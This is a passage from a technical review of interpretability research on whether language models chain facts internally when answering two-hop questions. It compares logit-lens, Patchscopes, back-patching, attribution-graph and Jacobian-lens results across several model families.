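If C rises as α increases from zero, stronger recall brings the model's two-hop answer closer to its answer when the question names Stevie Wonder directly. The test works even when the model is wrong about his mother, because it can give the same wrong name to both questions.

The table shows how often each test succeeded, at the layer where it succeeded most.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
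|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Stronger recall makes the answer more consistent | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Yang and colleagues found substantial evidence for the first step and moderate evidence for the second, and found that only the first improves with model size. They suggest this could explain why the compositionality gap didn't close as GPT-3 models grew.

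Changing the relation is the better test of the first step. The model might associate "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder whatever the prompt asks about the song, which would raise the score in the first row without any lookup. When only the relation changes, both prompts include the song, so this association can't explain the difference. The result is therefore quite convincing for the largest model, but less so for the smaller two.

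Both steps succeeded together in up to 46% of prompts for the smallest model when the researchers changed the song, compared with 25% by chance. But if the two successes had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be about

0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45.

The average therefore gives no evidence that a model is more likely to use the bridge entity in prompts where it finds that entity. Results for some types of question were much stronger than the average. In the 70-billion-weight model, 12 of the 52 types, or 23%, passed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence of both steps. One type, about the national anthem of the country that a given president leads, passed in all three models. Countries were also the easiest bridge entities in SOCRATES.

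The test of the second step records only whether consistency goes up or down, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. It also changes one layer at a time, but a model might use several layers together or combine the facts in another way. The researchers therefore think their figures may understate how often models chain facts. The finding about model size comes from one 2023 model family, and newer models give much better direct answers.

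### When each lookup happens

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", looking for John Lennon at the end of the song title and for Yoko Ono at the last token, "is". They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each part correctly on its own.

| Model | Bridge entity readable: right answers | Bridge entity readable: wrong answers | Final answer readable: right answers | Final answer readable: wrong answers |
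|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

In most of the models, the bridge entity was almost as readable when the model failed as when it succeeded, so the models apparently often completed the first lookup but failed at the second.

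The choice of tool affects where the first lookup seems to happen. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge entity could first be read with Patchscopes at about layer 9 on average, while Yang and colleagues' recall test, which uses the logit lens, did best at layer 31, at the end of the network. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one marks a first appearance and the other a peak, but Patchscopes can be used to find entities in early layers that don't show up with the logit lens. Someone who relied on the logit lens alone might conclude that the bridge entity appears too late to be useful.

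Patchscopes can produce the opposite error. It puts the hidden state into a new prompt and runs it through more layers, and those layers may add information that the hidden state didn't contain. A hidden state that represents only the song "Imagine" could lead the model to write about John Lennon, because the model learned in pretraining who recorded it. A successful reading shows that the model can get from this hidden state to Lennon, but not that it had already done so while answering the question.

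Biran and colleagues therefore also checked whether information about the bridge entity reaches the last token. In one test, they stopped the last token from attending to the end of the song title for seven layers at a time and recorded whether the answer changed. In two others, they looked for the bridge entity at the last token itself. At least one of the three tests found a transfer in 78% or more of the questions each model answered correctly, mostly in the middle layers.

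Their explanation for the failures is that models start the second lookup too late, in layers that may not hold the second fact. If a slow first lookup were the usual cause, the bridge entity should appear in later layers on questions that models get wrong. It did in Llama 3 8B, at about layer 12 instead of layer 9. In the other models the difference was much smaller relative to their depth, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed. So a slow first lookup probably accounts for only some of the failures. The missing second fact could account for more, since it would cause a failure even when the first lookup finished on time.

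### Copying a later hidden state back

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position. The table shows how many of the wrong answers became correct with at least one choice of layers.

| Model | Patched at the end of the song title | Patched at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
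| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching counts as successful on a question if any one choice of layers produces the right answer, and a model with 32 layers offers 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 ways to choose a later layer and an earlier one. With that many attempts, a model might sometimes produce the right name by luck. It would help to compare how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer, such as the spouse of another singer. Correct answers stayed correct 100% of the time, but this also required only one successful choice of layers per question, so it doesn't show that any one pair would be safe to use on every question. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

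The layers where back-patching worked are more informative than the totals. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, it succeeded most often when the researchers moved a hidden state from the upper layers to the lower ones. The missing facts may be only in the lower layers, or the move may help by giving the model more layers in which to finish, even if the upper layers hold the facts too. Feng and colleagues' experiments on where fine-tuning stores a new fact separate these explanations better, because they changed the fact's location and not the amount of computation.

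Zhang and colleagues found more specific evidence in their eight-layer model, which identifies the bridge entity in its first five layers. They used a linear function to predict the hidden state after the last layer from the one after layer 5. This worked almost perfectly for single facts, which supports their view that the upper layers do little with them. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

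Researchers also tested whether the upper layers could use the bridge entity whichever fact led to it. If they could, then when two facts lead to the same entity, the hidden state from one should work in place of the hidden state from the other. Early in training, swapping them usually broke the answer. As swaps began to succeed, the model also got better at new combinations of facts. This suggests that the model has to represent the entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

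### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement model with 30 million features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They grouped related features and labeled each group, for example "Texas", before testing what it did.

In the attribution graph, features for the prompt words "Dallas" and "capital" activate two other groups of features. The "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activate a group the researchers call "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both make "Austin" more likely, partly through a group called "say Austin".

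The researchers tested these connections in Claude itself by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. So the model seems to work out separately which state the prompt means and what kind of answer it needs, then combine the two.

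The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that represented California. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, which made the model answer "Sacramento". They also tried other places, and for some that weren't US states, they had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

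The swap is strong evidence that the Texas step helps to produce the answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and nothing in it referred to California. But the graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the swap doesn't measure how much that path normally contributes. The researchers pushed the "Texas" features below zero, further than they would go in ordinary use, so the result shows only that a strong enough change to the state features can override the direct path. Blocking only the direct connections and measuring how much less likely "Austin" becomes would be a better test of the path's contribution.

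The method also leaves some of the computation unexplained. It takes the attention patterns from the real model as given, so it can't show why the model attended to "Dallas" at the right moment. The graph also includes uninterpretable error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

Other researchers have traced the same sentence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses it as an example for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model labeled the features, and its labels included Dallas, Texas, "say capital city", and "capital" in the financial sense, which was presumably activated by the word alone. Finding similar features again is reassuring, but these studies repeat a single easy question, which Lindsey and colleagues had chosen from the cases where their method worked.

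### Swapping the intermediate step in more questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, applies a similar swap to 50 two-hop prompts. It uses a new version of the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, that corrects for the different forms in which layers represent information. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change to the hidden state there affects the final hidden state h_final, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

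J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

The new lens multiplies a hidden state by J_ℓ before applying the model's final step. The ordinary logit lens skips this multiplication. The new lens also gives each word in the vocabulary a direction within the hidden state, so researchers can swap two words without changing anything else.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens output included "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Over all 50 prompts, swapping the bridge entity for a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that fit the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

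The direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", so the exchange could work without a second lookup. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two exchanges took effect. Exchanging the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the models used it before they had computed the answer.

This is the best evidence so far that large commercial models use the bridge entity in more than a few hand-picked cases. It doesn't mean that they chain facts in 70% of two-hop questions, because an exchange could fail either when the model was using a shortcut or when the lens didn't capture the bridge entity properly. The basic lens can only represent single-token words, which leaves out most people's full names.

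Exchanges also worked better for some kinds of entity than for others. In a related test, the researchers replaced one item with another in prompts that named it, such as "the capital of France is". Exchanging "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. These exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Models also did poorly with years in SOCRATES, so numbers may be harder for them to pass from one step to the next. But the researchers note that the lens may simply be bad at finding small numbers.

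The same paper contains a clear example of information that is readable but not used. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" showed up in the lens whatever they asked it to do. When they replaced it with "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Researchers who find a bridge entity in a hidden state therefore still need to test whether the model uses it.

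### Whether longer chains follow the order of the layers

If models look up one fact after another, each bridge entity in a long chain should appear in a later layer than the one before it, and the answer should appear last. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with two- to four-step questions from MQuAKE, a dataset about real facts. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions where the model got both the full answer and every separate fact right.

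The table gives the average layer at which the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject, and the average layer at which the answer became readable at the last token.

| Steps | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

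On two-step questions, the answer appeared well after the bridge entity, as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, it appeared before even the first bridge entity. This was still true after Liu and colleagues filtered out noisy Patchscopes output. GPT-J's averages don't show this reversal, but its four-step figures come from only 42 questions. Among individual questions, reversals became more common as chains got longer.

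At the last token, the order was reversed. In Llama 3 8B's four-step questions, the answer became readable at about layer 4, the third bridge entity at layer 6, the second at layer 13 and the first at layer 19. Biran and colleagues' data shows a milder reversal in two-step questions. In three of their six models, the answer became readable at the last token slightly earlier, on average, than the bridge entity. This is consistent with their account, because the bridge entity had already become readable at the song title. Attention can pass the necessary information about John Lennon to the last token without making his name readable there.

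Liu and colleagues propose that a model's early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, rather than one at a time, and that later attention layers pick out the answer that fits. In their account, the apparent chain of lookups is only the most likely order in which these facts become readable. A model fails if its early layers recall too little about the later steps, or if its attention layers don't select the answer strongly enough.

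This conflicts with Biran and colleagues' explanation, in which a model can't begin the second lookup until it has finished the first. Back-patching doesn't show whether that explanation is right, because running the early layers again could let the model complete a delayed lookup or give those layers another chance to recall the right facts.

But an answer readable at layer 4 may just be a good guess. If a question ends by asking for a continent, its last few words are enough to suggest "Europe", whoever the question is about. Recording the earliest layer where the answer is readable makes this worse, because a single lucky reading in an early layer counts. Liu and colleagues could check for this by changing the subject of each question and measuring how often the original answer is still readable at the same layer.

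The paper's own causal test also weakens its challenge. The test disturbed hidden states at different positions and measured how much less likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens mattered more than disturbing the subject, which suggests that GPT-J does rely on early guesses. In Llama 3 8B, which showed the clearest reversal, it mattered much less, so that model made little use of the answer that was readable early.

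The order of the steps is easier to see when a model can't guess the result from related facts. Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the Jacobian lens found 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Patching confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where it appeared. The problem used numbers from the prompt rather than stored facts, but it shows that a large model can carry out dependent steps in order within one forward pass. One reasonable reading of both results is that models work through the steps in order when they have to, and also make early guesses when the question makes guessing easy. Liu and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, so larger ones may rely less on such guesses.

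### Recall and reasoning on other tasks

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared tasks that mostly need recall with tasks that need more work on the facts, though they didn't study two-hop questions. They trained probes on three models' hidden states just before the answer to predict the right option in multiple-choice questions. On two science tests that mostly need recall, the probes' accuracy rose steadily through the middle and late layers. On a logic test and a maths test, it stayed close to the baseline of always choosing the most common option in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Qwen 2.5 7B was a partial exception, with 46% on the logic test against a baseline of 28%.

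One might expect the probes to do better if models routinely recalled the answers to hard questions in their early layers, as Liu and colleagues suggest for long chains. But the tasks differ, and the models may not have worked out the answers at all by that point. The study also changed nothing inside the models, so it can only show correlations.

The study's test scores are closer to Yang and colleagues' finding about size. Across 16 models, larger models in a family outscored smaller ones more consistently on recall than on reasoning. Larger models often differ in their training too, so size may not be the cause of these differences. Asking for a chain of thought raised reasoning scores in 14 of the models and recall scores in 9.

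The study also found that the early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to respond differently to different tests, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers made every prompt end with the same word. This matters for the dispute over layer order because Liu and colleagues also read their early answers at the last token, and two-step and four-step questions may end differently. Some of the apparent change with longer chains could therefore come from the wording of the questions.
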